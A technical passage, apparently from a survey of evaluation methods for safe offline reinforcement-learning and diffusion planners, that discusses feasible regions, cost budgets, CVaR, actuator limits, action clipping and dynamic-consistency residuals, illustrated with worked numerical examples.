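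Setting the budget to zero does not fix this. Predicted future cost is a sum of non-negative numbers, so a network must output exactly zero for a safe state, and even a small error makes it treat that state as unsafe. FISOR instead predicts the worst future violation, a measure that FOCAL later adopted. Since h is negative in permitted states, a prediction can be slightly wrong and still have the right sign. When Zheng and colleagues switched back to the sum on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the average return fell from 0.39 to −0.03. Despite the extra caution, the resulting policy exceeded the limit on two of the eight tasks, while FISOR stayed within it on all of them.

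#### States from which a violation can still be avoided

FISOR, like FOCAL after it, counts a state as feasible if some policy can still avoid every future violation. The set of all such states, called the feasible region, is smaller than the set of permitted states, as the point mass shows. In the straight-line plan, the mass is at (1, 0) at second 2, moving forwards at 2 metres per second. Its next position is already fixed at (3, 0), because an acceleration changes the velocity first and the position a second later. But if the mass brakes and turns as hard as it can at second 2, it goes from (3, 0) to (4, 1), which is 1.41 metres from the pillar's centre and outside its 1.2-metre radius.

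The plan does not brake or turn. At second 3 the mass is at (3, 0), 80 centimetres short of the pillar and still moving at 2 metres per second. No action can keep it from reaching the pillar's centre at (5, 0) a second later, so the state at second 3 is infeasible even though it is permitted. In a log of positions, the failure appears at second 4, two seconds after the planner made its mistake at second 2.

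FISOR makes the same split in training as FOCAL, seeking reward in feasible states and smaller violations in infeasible ones. It imitates some recorded actions more heavily than others, and in feasible states it ignores any action that would leave the feasible region. Without the rule for infeasible states, FISOR went over the limit on five of six tasks, and its normalised cost on CarGoal2 rose from 0.33 to 5.46. A policy that has never learned to recover from infeasible states stays in them, so a test should include some runs that start there.

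Later work has kept this division. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, 2026) applies it to an agent that learns by trial and error. FOCAL generates each action in a single pass instead of by repeated denoising. On the Walker2d speed-limit task, Keswani and colleagues ran 1,000 steps in 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR.

Safety tests have changed less than the methods they evaluate. Zheng and colleagues designed FISOR for zero violations but judged it by average cost, using the same limits that FOCAL's tests later used. On CarPush2, where the limit was 10, FISOR's normalised cost was 0.89, so a policy with an average cost of 8.9 per run counted as safe. FISOR's cost rounded to 0.00 on only 7 of the 26 tasks, and FOCAL's on 10. The published evidence supports a low average cost for both methods, but on most tasks it rules out the zero violations they were designed for.

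### Where some cost is tolerable

A ban on all violations makes sense when each violation is a disaster, but less sense when violations are undesirable but ordinary. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) trained a ship-steering policy, BCRL, on about two years of vessel tracks from the Singapore Strait. The policy incurs a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In the congested test scenarios, human captains had a close-quarters rate of 30%, so they would fail a zero-violation rule.

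BCRL was compared with three other offline methods that can work with different budgets. CAPS switches between several trained policies, LSPC generates actions from a compressed representation, and CCAC takes the budget as an input.

| | Close-quarters rate | Reached the goal | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 4.44 |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 3.65 |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 5.67 |
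| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 8.47 |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 21.41 |

Planners with lower close-quarters rates reached the goal less often. CCAC had the lowest rate, but it never reached the goal and travelled at nearly five times the captains' speed. The other ships in the simulation replayed their recorded tracks and did not react, so rates in real traffic may differ. An evaluator would also want a second constraint that allows no actual collisions.

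#### Spending a budget step by step

BCRL extends the feasible region to budgets, so a state is feasible for a given budget if the lowest expected future cost from it fits within that budget. The policy tracks the remaining budget and may take only actions whose lowest expected future cost fits within it. If outcomes are deterministic, subtracting each cost from the remaining budget is enough to keep every run within the original budget.

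Chance breaks this simple bookkeeping. Suppose the remaining budget is 10, and an action that costs nothing leads with equal probability to a harmless state or to one where at least 16 of further cost is unavoidable. The lowest expected cost is 8, so the policy may take the action. If it is unlucky, it needs 16 and has 10, and no action is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget by a different rule:

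new budget = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a)) / γ

Here δ is the old budget, Q(s, a) is the lowest expected future cost after action a, V(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the state reached, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the policy in the example gets a new budget of 16 + (10 − 8) = 18 in the unlucky state and 0 + (10 − 8) = 2 in the harmless one. These average 10, and Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the expected cost stays within the original budget if V and Q are exact. An unlucky run can still have a cost of 18, so anyone who needs every run to stay within 10 has to check each run's cost.

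### What to record about each violation

A count of violations treats a scrape and a head-on collision alike. To tell them apart, an evaluator can use the signed distance to the boundary of the forbidden set F:

h(s) = +dist(s, ∂F) if s is in F, and −dist(s, ∂F) if it is not

where ∂F is the boundary and dist the shortest distance to it. For the pillar this is h = 1.2 − √((x − 5)² + y²). The violation depth of a run is the largest value of h along the way, or zero if h never becomes positive:

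depth = max(0, max over t of h(s_t))

The straight line through the pillar has a depth of 1.2 metres. In a run without violations, the largest h shows how close the path came to the pillar, which distinguishes a planner that clears it by a centimetre from one that clears it by a metre.

The measured depth of a violation depends on how often the evaluator checks the mass's position. The weak actions of the third plan put the mass 20 centimetres inside the pillar at second 4, but on the straight path from (3, 0) to (5, 1) the mass passes within 0.89 metres of the pillar's centre, a depth of 31 centimetres. The evaluator could miss a faster mass's violation entirely. At 3 metres per second, the mass could be at (3.5, 0) one second and (6.5, 0) the next, 30 centimetres clear of the pillar both times, even though it went through the centre in between. The evaluator should therefore check the executed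 run at a finer time step than the planner uses.

Many benchmarks supply only a flag for safe or unsafe. FOCAL builds its two-valued h from such a flag, as FISOR did, so the predicted worst violation doesn't indicate how deep the violation is. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan et al., 2026) also uses a two-valued h, because a continuous one is often unavailable in practice. A two-valued h is reasonable for training a planner, but in a simulator an evaluator can usually use the objects' positions to calculate the distance, whatever signal the planner learned from.

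The definition of "cost" also needs checking, because it varies between papers. Zheng and colleagues describe the typical cost of a step as max(h, 0), which grows with depth into the unsafe region, while Xue and colleagues count 1 for every unsafe state. A step 20 centimetres inside the pillar has a cost of 0.2 by the first definition and 1 by the second.

An evaluation should report both the total time in violation and the longest unbroken violation. A motor may survive ten short periods above its temperature limit but burn out during one continuous period of the same total length. Seconds are better units than steps because step length varies between tasks. Each constraint needs its own row in the results, because quantities such as metres inside a pillar and metres per second above a speed limit can't be meaningfully added.

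#### Two planners with the same mean cost

Suppose an evaluator runs two planners 100 times each, for 100 steps per run, and counts a cost of 1 for every step in the forbidden zone. Planner A enters the zone for one step in every run, to a depth of 0.01 metres. Planner B stays out of the zone in 99 runs and spends the whole of the other run inside it, at a depth of 0.5 metres.

| Measure | Planner A | Planner B |
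|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per run | 1 | 1 |
| Runs with a violation | 100% | 1% |
| Greatest violation depth | 0.01 m | 0.5 m |
| Longest unbroken violation | 1 step | 100 steps |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of runs | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of the worst run | 1 | 100 |

Only the mean cost fails to separate them. (The share of all steps in violation is 1% for both, but that is just the mean cost divided by 100.)

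With a budget of 1, both planners pass if only their average over runs has to stay within the budget. Only A passes if every run has to stay within it. Only B passes if at least 95% of runs have to be free of violations, because every run of A contains a violation. Neither passes if no step may violate the constraint.

Which planner is better depends on what the boundary represents. If an engineer drew it 5 centimetres outside a machine as a margin, A never touches anything, and planning with a slightly wider margin might remove its violations. If the boundary is somebody's skin, A makes contact every time. B's bad run was in the forbidden zone from the first step, so it must have started there, and no planner can change its starting state. But the evaluator can ask how quickly it was possible to leave. If three steps would have been enough, the planner is responsible for the remaining 97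 steps.

#### The worst runs

The mean cost of the worst runs is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For N runs and a chosen fraction α:

CVaR_α = (sum of the αN largest costs) / (αN)

For planner B, the worst 5% consists of one run with a cost of 100 and four with a cost of 0, so CVaR is 100 / 5 = 20. Changing the fraction α to 1% gives 100, 10% gives 10, and including all the runs gives the ordinary mean of 1. An evaluator who picks α after seeing the results can therefore move B's score between 1 and 100, so the test plan should specify α.

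CVaR is never lower than the mean, so a limit on it is stricter than the same limit on average cost. It also uses very little of the data, since the worst 5% of a DSRL evaluation with 20 episodes per policy is a single episode. CVaR can also be computed for depth, which may be more useful than cost for collisions.

### Which budgets to test

The 2023 DSRL protocol tests each method under three budgets and averages the normalised costs. Suppose a planner produces these results:

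| Budget | Mean cost | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Average of the three | | 0.9 |

The planner exceeds the tightest budget by 80%, but its results under the loose budgets bring the average down to 0.9, which counts as safe.

A planner can pass on average normalised cost while ignoring the budget. If its cost is always c, its average over budgets of 10, 20 and 40 is c × (1/10 + 1/20 + 1/40) / 3, which stays below 1 as long as c is below about 17.1. With Safety-Gymnasium's budgets of 20, 40 and 80, the threshold is about 34.3. An evaluator should therefore report the normalised cost for each budget and base the verdict on the highest.

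Reporting reward and cost separately also shows whether a planner responds to its cost budget. In the table, cost moves the wrong way, rising from 12 to 18 when the budget tightens from 20 to 10. Zheng and colleagues saw the same problem in some of the methods they tested. FISOR takes no budget as input, so testing it under three budgets changes only the number that its cost is divided by.

BCRL's main result has this weakness. Its normalised cost was below 1 on all 38 DSRL tasks, but each figure averages three budgets and three training runs. On PointButton1, Brahmanage and Kumar report 0.79 ± 2.10. If the second number is a standard deviation, the spread shows a failure, as it did for FOCAL on CarGoal2, because at least one of the averaged costs must have been more than four times its budget. On HalfCheetah-Velocity they report 0.62 ± 0.27, which is far more reassuring, but the paper marks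 both tasks as safe in bold.

#### Budgets that change after training

A warehouse robot might have a cost budget of 10 when the building is empty and 1 when people are about. If the operator can't retrain the planner for each case, the planner has to take the budget as an input, and an evaluator has to test it on budgets both seen and unseen in training. BCRL trains for this by pairing each recorded action with budgets drawn at random, from the lowest that could cover the action's future cost up to the highest possible, so it can learn from the whole dataset under many budgets.

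*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDGD, a diffusion planner for changing cost limits. SDGD gives the cost limit to the denoising network as an extra input, as the Decision Diffuser does with the desired return. This input steers generation towards trajectories that satisfy the limit. For reward, SDGD uses classifier guidance, as Diffuser does.

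The planner does not steer by predicted cost because these predictions are poor while a plan is still very noisy. Chen and colleagues found that they correlated only weakly and erratically with the true cost on several DSRL tasks. When they swapped the two routes, so that predicted cost steered the plan, the planner exceeded the cost limit on every task in the comparison. On CarButton1, its normalised cost was 2.01 instead of 0.63.

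With tempting recordings, nudging towards reward can also raise cost, so SDGD changes the returns that its reward network learns from. If a recorded stretch incurs any cost in its first few steps, SDGD subtracts enough from its return to rank it below every stretch that doesn't. It doesn't penalize costs further ahead, because the machine replans after executing the first few steps, and a later plan can still avoid those costs.

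Chen and colleagues tested all methods on the 38 tasks with a single cost limit of 10, which avoids the averaging problem. SDGD stayed within the limit on 36 tasks, FISOR on 27, CAPS on 21 and CCAC on 20. SDGD clearly failed the other two, with normalised costs of 2.74 on PointCircle1 and 4.56 on DroneCircle. On seven of the tasks it passed, its normalised cost was between 0.90 and 0.98, and the results table gives no spread. A planner whose average cost is just under the limit will probably exceed it in many individual runs.

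FISOR's results also differ between papers. On CarPush1, with the same limit of 10, Zheng and colleagues reported a normalised cost of 0.28, while Chen and colleagues reported 1.75. Both papers give the same figures for CDT and CPQ on that task. The label "safe" therefore applies to a particular trained policy in a particular test and may not apply to the method in general.

In a further test, the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 10 during a run. SDGD kept its cost below the current limit throughout and earned more reward as the limit loosened. An evaluator scoring such a run has to compare each segment's cost with that segment's limit. For example, costs of 4, 2 and 5 add up to 11, which is below the combined limit of 14, but the first segment's cost is four times its limit.

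This schedule only loosens the limit. Tightening it is harder, because the machine may already be in a state from which it cannot meet the new limit. Suppose the point mass is allowed to clip the pillar until second 3, when it is at (3, 0) and moving at 2 metres per second. No planner can comply once that permission ends. A fair test would also tighten the limit, and would check at each change whether any policy could still meet it.

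### Recordings with few violations

FISOR and its successors learn which states are unsafe from recorded violations. There may be very few of these where a violation could wreck the machine or hurt someone. Xue and colleagues describe an operator who stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded state is collision-free, but without the operator the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Because such data contain no violations, a model trained on them learns that these states are safe.

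To measure how much worse existing methods perform without unsafe training data, researchers removed all of it from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They then trained the methods on the remaining data, with and without PROCO, their proposed remedy. Normalised cost is the cost divided by 10.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average return | Average normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 0.50 | 10.70 |
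| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| CAPS | 1 | 0.38 | 4.96 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| LSPC | 2 | 0.38 | 6.99 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 0.19 | 1.44 |

FISOR did worst on cost of the three, although it stayed within the limit on every task when Zheng and colleagues trained it on data with violations. Without violations in its training data, it could not identify the states that lead to them and optimised only for reward. Plain cloning of the violation-free data also failed, with an average normalised cost of 4.44 and costs over the limit on all 17 tasks.

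PROCO makes up the missing violations in a learned simulation:

1. A large language model reads a description of the constraint and writes a cost function, with instructions to make it stricter than the real one.
2. The program checks that this function flags every one of up to 100 known unsafe examples and only an acceptable share of the safe recordings. If it doesn't, the language model tries again.
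3. A set of networks learns from the recordings how the system moves.
4. Starting from recorded states, the program simulates short stretches of future behaviour with some random variation in the actions, and keeps the stretches that end up in a violation.
5. The danger model learns from these as well as from the recordings. The reward model and the policy still learn from the recordings alone.

The deliberately strict cost function helps because simulation errors build up with every step. Slightly enlarging the forbidden zone puts doomed states fewer steps away from it, so a shorter simulation can find the violation. In the navigation tasks, where the motion is harder to learn, longer simulations made the policy less safe.

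Adding PROCO to FISOR also cuts return sharply, from 0.50 to 0.14. Xue and colleagues set zero violations as the goal, but only two of the 15 tasks that FISOR with PROCO passed had a cost of 0.00. When they restored all the unsafe data, PROCO still reduced both cost and return, so its advantage is clearest when the data contains few violations.

Xue and colleagues also compared how PROCO and a FISOR model trained on many violations classified individual states. PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when the FISOR model classified it as unsafe. This is encouraging, but the FISOR model is also learned and may itself misclassify some states.

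An evaluator should measure violations with the real constraint, not with any of these learned functions. PROCO's function is too strict by design, and one trained only on safe recordings will miss violations. Some test runs should start where the operator used to step in, because the recordings never show what would have happened otherwise.

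## Checking whether the planned actions are possible

A machine can crash even if every state in its plan is safe, because the plan may require forces that the motors or brakes cannot produce. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 2 m/s towards a wall 1.5 metres away, and its plan is to brake at 2 m/s². The stopping distance is v² / 2a = 4 / 4 = 1 metre, so in the plan the vehicle stops half a metre short of the wall. But the brakes can slow it at only 1 m/s², so it needs 4 / 2 = 2 metres to stop. It hits the wall after one second, at √(4 − 2 × 1 × 1.5) = 1 m/s.

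The planned states are safe and follow from the planned actions, so the plan fails only one of the three requirements, admissibility. Replanning would not have stopped the vehicle in time. With 1.5 metres left, its brakes can stop it only from about 1.73 m/s or less, and it was moving faster than that, so it was already in an infeasible state. It needed to start braking half a metre earlier.

### Two meanings of "admissible"

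In Huang and colleagues' three requirements, "admissible" describes a plan's actions. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) calls a sequence of states admissible if some sequence of permitted actions would produce it, whether or not the plan lists those actions. This definition suits plans made only of states, but the paper also calls the set of permitted actions "admissible".

The definitions disagree about some plans. The point mass's swerve with weak actions is admissible under the first definition because it contains only permitted accelerations, but not under the second, because its states would need a sideways acceleration of 2. Overwriting the early turn's accelerations with 3s makes it fail the first definition, but it still passes the second because permitted accelerations could produce its states.

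A plan that is admissible in the first sense and dynamically consistent always meets the second definition, because its own actions produce its states. A claim of "admissible trajectories" in DDAT is therefore about both the physics and the motors, while a zero in Huang and colleagues' admissibility results is only about the motors.

### Limits on torque, speed, power and rate of change

The simplest limit is a fixed range for each action. Gymnasium is a library of simulated tasks, and its *Walker2D* page lists six joint torques, each between −1 and 1. The page labels them in newton metres, but the number sent to an actuator can differ from the torque it produces. According to the *XML Reference* for MuJoCo, the physics simulator that runs this task, a gear setting can scale the actuator's force.

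A power limit makes the permitted torque depend on the state, because a motor's mechanical power is its torque times its speed. Suppose a motor can give up to 10 newton metres and 50 watts. At 10 radians per second, a planned torque of 8 newton metres is within the torque limit but needs 80 watts, so checking only the action column will miss the violation.

A speed limit may apply to a state or to an action. If the actions are target positions, as they can be in Diffusion Policy, the tester has to divide the distance between successive targets by the time step to find the implied speed.

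Actuators also need time to change their output. If r is the fastest permitted change per second and Δt the length of a step, the limit is:

|a(k) − a(k − 1)| ≤ r × Δt

Suppose the vehicle has stronger brakes that can reach 2 m/s² but take half a second to do so. The vehicle covers 0.92 metres while the braking builds up and another 0.56 metres at full strength. It stops after 1.48 metres, 2 centimetres from the wall, although no planned action exceeded the brakes' maximum. A tester should also compare the first action of each plan with the action the machine is already executing. Otherwise a planner that replans often can start every plan with a sudden jump and still pass.

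When Bouvier and colleagues tested an ordinary diffusion planner on a four-legged robot, its commands occasionally made the motors vibrate and overwork until they locked up. The vibration suggests that the commands reversed too quickly, which a limit on command size alone would not catch.

Even a permitted action may take effect late. mjlab, a robot simulator built on MuJoCo, includes an example that delays commands by two to five physics steps. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels another 20 centimetres for every tenth of a second its brakes are late to respond.

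Huang and colleagues mention torque, speed and power limits, but their locomotion and maze tests use only fixed ranges. Finding zero violations in those tests doesn't show whether the planned actions stay within limits on power or rate of change.

### Measuring the excess

For an actuator i with a permitted range from l to u, the excess at step k is:

e_i(k) = max(0, a_i(k) − u, l − a_i(k))

The greatest excess, or violation depth for actions, is the largest e_i(k) in the plan. The share of steps over the limit is the fraction of steps on which at least one actuator exceeds its range. The total excess is the sum of e_i(k) × Δt over all steps for one actuator. The table applies these measures to three one-second braking plans with 0.1-second steps, for brakes that can give at most 1 m/s² of deceleration.

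| Planned braking | Greatest excess | Steps over the limit | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² throughout | 1 m/s² | 100% | 1 m/s |
| 1.1 m/s² throughout | 0.1 m/s² | 100% | 0.1 m/s |
| 2 m/s² for one step, then 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 10% | 0.1 m/s |

The first plan, which hit the wall, has a total excess equal to the speed of the impact. This is because the total excess is the speed that the vehicle was supposed to lose but didn't when the brakes gave only their maximum. The other two plans would each leave the vehicle 0.1 m/s faster than planned, although one's greatest excess is ten times the other's. That difference matters more if the motor tries to follow the excessive commands, because a brief spike may trip a fuse, while a long, slight overload may overheat the windings.

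None of the three measures shows how much harm the excess does. If the first plan starts ten metres from the wall, the vehicle stops after two metres instead of one, still well short of the wall.

The share of steps that contain an excess depends on the number of actuators. If each of Walker2d's six joints is over its limit on 5% of steps, independently of the others, about 26% of steps contain an excess. The greatest excess also depends on the number of actuators when a study combines them into one measure. Huang and colleagues define it as the straight-line distance from the action to the permitted set, so an excess of 0.67 on Walker2d could come from one joint at 1.67 or all six at about 1.27. Reporting each joint separately avoids this.

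A report of how far actions exceed a limit should also state the limit. Huang and colleagues give the Maze2D limit as ±0.1 in their main text and ±0.9 in an appendix, so an excess of 0.1 is either 100% or 11% of the limit. The appendix is probably right, because the task's original range is ±1 and the unconstrained planners exceeded the tightened limit by about 0.1, as they would if they still used the whole original range.

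### When the simulator changes the action

Many simulators and motor drivers cut an excessive action back to the limit, which is called clipping or clamping. The return then results from actions the planner did not choose. For example, clipping the point mass's hard swerve halves its sideways accelerations to those of the swerve with weak actions, so the mass passes through the pillar's edge. If the pillar is a marked-off area rather than a solid object, the mass still reaches the target at second 6, and its return is −6, as planned.

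Clipping can happen in several places. MuJoCo can clamp the control input to one range and the resulting force to another, and can do so automatically if the model file supplies a range. An action within the control range can therefore still hit the force limit. For example, a position controller may accept a target angle but be unable to produce the force needed to reach it in time. The tester needs to record the actuator's force as well as its input.

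Gymnasium also has an optional wrapper, ClipAction, that clips actions before they reach the simulator. In its example for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the action (5, −2, 0) becomes (1, −1, 0). Since version 1.0.0, the wrapped task reports an action range from minus infinity to infinity, because it accepts any number. A test program that reads its limits from the wrapped task will find no violations, so it should read them from the unwrapped task.

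OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium succeeded, treats clipping as correct behaviour. Qodo's *Validating Action Space Dimensions and Boundaries in OpenAI Gym* reproduces a test that adds 100 to one part of an action already at its upper limit and requires the next observation to be identical. The test doesn't check the reward, which might differ if the task calculates its action penalty before clipping. Walker2d's penalty is 0.001 times the squared size of the action at each step. Raising all six torques from 1 to 1.67 would therefore lower the reward by only 0.011 per step, while the robot receives 1 per step for staying upright, so the reward would do little to reveal out-of-range actions.

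Other software handles excessive actions differently. PettingZoo, a library for tasks with several agents, has one wrapper that clips an excessive action and logs a warning, and another that stops with an error. According to a 2025 answer on MathWorks' *How to set boundaries for action in reinforcement leaning?*, MATLAB automatically clips actions for agents that use the learning algorithms DDPG, TD3 or SAC, but not PPO. Simulators can also clip states. Gymnasium-Robotics' *Point Maze*, where a ball moves through a maze, limits the force to ±1 and the ball's velocity to ±5 m/s.

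Turning clipping off creates the opposite error, because the planner may get its return from forces the real machine can't produce. MuJoCo has a global setting that disables clipping of control inputs. Running the same planner with and without clipping is still useful, since a large drop in return with clipping on shows that the planner relied on those forces.

If the real machine clips actions in the same way as the test, the closed-loop run already includes the effects of clipping, so a planner that performs safely and well in that run should not fail merely for proposing a torque of 1.2. But once the machine clips an action, the planned states after that point are usually wrong, so a safety check on them is unreliable. A tester should record each action both as the planner proposed it and as the actuator received it, and report how often the two differ.

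### Action limits on Walker2d and Adroit

Huang and colleagues measured the greatest action excess of seven planners. On Walker2d, they used two sets of recordings, one from a partly trained policy (medium) and one that also includes expert runs (medium-expert). They also tested the planners on the Adroit task, in which a simulated robot hand with 30 action values has to grasp an object and move it.

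| Planner | Medium-expert: excess | Return | Medium: excess | Return | Adroit: excess | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| Truncation | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| Classifier guidance | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| Flow matching | 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.07 |
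| Decision Diffuser | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| SAD-Flower | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.05 |

Truncation, classifier guidance and SafeDiffuser modify a diffusion planner so that its plans stay within limits on states. SAD-Flower corrects both states and actions while it generates a plan. Returns are normalised so that 1 is the upper reference.

A planner's return is a poor guide to whether its planned actions were possible. On the medium-expert data, Diffuser and plain flow matching had almost the same return, but Diffuser's excess over the action limits was more than four times as large. On Adroit, all seven returns were between 1.01 and 1.07, while the excess ranged from 0 to 0.62. If the simulator clamped the actions, as simulators usually do, Diffuser's return of 1.06 on Walker2d came from weaker torques than it had planned.

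The action limit on Walker2d is the simulator's own range of −1 to 1, so the recordings used to train the planners should already respect it. Diffuser nevertheless planned actions well outside that range, so training on permitted actions does not guarantee permitted plans. Huang and colleagues also sampled batches of flow-matching plans and rejected those that broke a constraint, but this only reduced the excess to 0.08 on the medium-expert data and 0.16 on the medium data.

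A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Flow matching's excess was much smaller than Diffuser's on the medium-expert data but about twice as large on Adroit. Decision Diffuser had no excess on Walker2d but an excess of 0.23 on Adroit. These figures give only the largest excess, so a reader cannot tell whether a planner exceeded the limit once or throughout the plan.

### Why permitted actions are not enough

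Decision Diffuser's inverse model learned from recorded actions that were within the limits, so it will probably propose similar actions even when no permitted action could produce the planned states. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, its actions stayed within the limits, but its dynamic consistency error was 0.69, almost the same as Diffuser's 0.71.

A developer can also remove the excess without fixing the plan. In the braking example, the planner could replace each planned deceleration of 2 m/s² with 1 m/s² and leave the planned positions unchanged. The plan would still show the vehicle stopping after one metre. All three measures of excess would be zero, but the vehicle would still hit the wall at 1 m/s.

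## Checking whether the plan obeys the system's dynamics

A braking plan is dynamically inconsistent if it shows the vehicle stopping in a shorter distance than its listed decelerations allow, even if the brakes can manage every one of them. A tester can find this fault only by comparing each planned state with the state the planned action would produce.

### Where impossible motions come from

Diffuser and similar planners never calculate one state from the one before, so they can produce a physically possible motion only by imitating the recordings. Such motions are rare. The simulated Hopper that Bouvier and colleagues used has 12 state values but only 3 actions, so the states it can reach in one step form a set of at most three dimensions inside a 12-dimensional space. For a four-legged Unitree robot, the reachable set has at most 12 dimensions in a 37-dimensional space. Almost any error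 in a generated state, however small, therefore puts it outside the reachable set.

Many of these errors are too small to matter, but some plans go straight through a wall. In a maze, recordings run along both sides of a wall, and two points on opposite sides may be close together even though the ball would have to go a long way round to travel between them. A network trained on recordings from both sides can start a path on one side and continue it on the other. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, found such plans among those Diffuser generated for the large Maze2D maze. A shortcut through a wall also tends to have a high predicted return. When Yuan Lu and colleagues had a planner choose among 500 candidates in Maze2D by predicted return, it sometimes picked plans that crossed walls or left the maze.

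A check of the planned states can miss the ball crossing a wall between two steps, but a check of the dynamics catches this because the simulator would stop the ball at the wall.

Stitched plans can also violate the dynamics where their pieces join. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) calls feasible transitions between neighbouring pieces the key challenge. Its planner generates overlapping pieces, lets each influence its neighbours while all are still noisy, and then blends the overlaps. Blending can itself introduce an error. Suppose two pieces both show a mass coasting at 1 metre per second, but one is a metre ahead of the other. If the blend moves evenly from the rear piece to the front one over ten steps, each step moves the mass 10 centimetres further than its planned velocity of 1 metre per second would.

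Averaging the dynamics error over a thousand steps can hide a few bad joins between trajectory segments, so a tester should measure the error at the joins separately. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) reports the mean squared dynamics error at the joins in a giant version of AntMaze, and finds that refining them with a diffusion model reduces the error substantially.

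### The error at each step

To find the error at one step, the tester puts the simulator in the planned state s(k − 1), applies the planned action, and subtracts the result from the next planned state:

r(k) = s(k) − f(s(k − 1), a(k − 1))

The one-step residual is the difference between the plan's next state and the state a simulator reaches by applying the planned action to the plan's current state. A consistent plan has a residual of zero at every step. Calculating the residual requires the planned actions and a simulator that can start from any state. Because the simulator restarts from the planned state at each step, an error at one step does not carry over into the next residual.

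Huang and colleagues combine the residuals of a whole plan into one number, half the sum of their squares:

V = ½ × Σ ‖r(k)‖²

where ‖r(k)‖ is the length of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squared components. V also has a meaning for systems that are partly random. If the true next state is f's output plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each component, the log-probability of the planned transitions is a constant minus V / σ². Balim and colleagues define the feasibility of a plan through a probability of this kind.

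Two plans for a point mass moving along a line show how V behaves. Each has 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. At every step, f adds 0.1 times the old velocity to the position and 0.1 times the acceleration to the velocity.

- **A sudden jump:** the mass starts at rest at position 0 with an acceleration of 1. After one step f gives a position of 0 and a velocity of 0.1, but the plan shows a position of 0.1 and a velocity of 1. The residual is (0.1, 0.9), its length is √0.82 or about 0.905, and it contributes 0.41 to V. The plan then coasts at 1 metre per second without further error, so V stays at 0.41.
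- **A steady drift:** the mass coasts at 1 metre per second with no acceleration. It should advance 0.1 metres per step, but the plan shows 0.11. Each residual has a length of 0.01, so V is 50 × ½ × 0.01² = 0.0025. After five seconds the plan puts the mass at 5.5 metres, and the real mass would be at 5.

The drifting plan's V is 164 times smaller than the jumping plan's, but the drifting plan still ends half a metre from where the mass would be. Because V squares the residuals, one large error counts far more than many small ones, so a tester should report the largest and average residuals as well as V.

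#### Units, plan length and step length

The length of a residual combines metres with metres per second, so it depends on the units. In the jump, the residual is (0.1, 0.9), and velocity accounts for about 99% of its squared length. If the tester switches positions to centimetres and leaves velocities in metres per second, the residual becomes (10, 0.9), and position accounts for about 99%.

One remedy is to divide the error in each component by that component's typical one-step change in the recordings. This is more informative than dividing by the component's overall spread. In a maze ten metres across, an error of 0.1 metres is small relative to the spread but may be as large as a whole step of movement. Reporting position and velocity errors separately, each in its own unit, also helps.

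V grows with the number of steps, so a 300-step plan has six times the V of a 50-step plan with the same error at each step. Averaging over steps fixes this, but the result still depends on the length of each step. If the tester describes the drifting plan in steps of 0.01 seconds, it has 500 residuals of 0.001 metres, and V falls from 0.0025 to 0.00025 even though the plan still ends half a metre off.

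Huang and colleagues' results for V are therefore comparable within a task but not between tasks. The Hopper and Walker2d figures are for the medium-expert data.

| Planner | Maze2D (large) | Hopper | Walker2d | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Decision Diffuser | 2.78 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flow matching | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| SAD-Flower | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

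Decision Diffuser's V was about 46 times Diffuser's in the maze but less than half of Diffuser's on Hopper, so a planner's V on one task is a poor guide to its V on another. SAD-Flower has the lowest V in each column, as expected, because it reduces V directly while it generates a plan. On Adroit its advantage over flow matching is only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.09. V also doesn't show how the error is distributed. A V of 0.71 could come from a single residual of length 1.19 or from 100 residuals of length 0.12.

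#### A check that needs no forces

Bouvier and colleagues point out that about half of a robot's state follows from the other half, because velocities determine how positions change. They use this to speed up their calculations, but a tester can also use it to check planned positions against planned velocities. The check requires no simulator or knowledge of the forces. It exposes the steady drift, where the position gains 0.11 metres per step at a planned speed of 1 metre per second.

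The comparison has to use the simulator's own rule for updating positions. One of MuJoCo's rules computes the new position from the new velocity instead of the old one. Under that rule, a position of 0.1 and a velocity of 1 are consistent, so the sudden jump passes, and only a check against the acceleration reveals the fault.

### Playing back the planned actions

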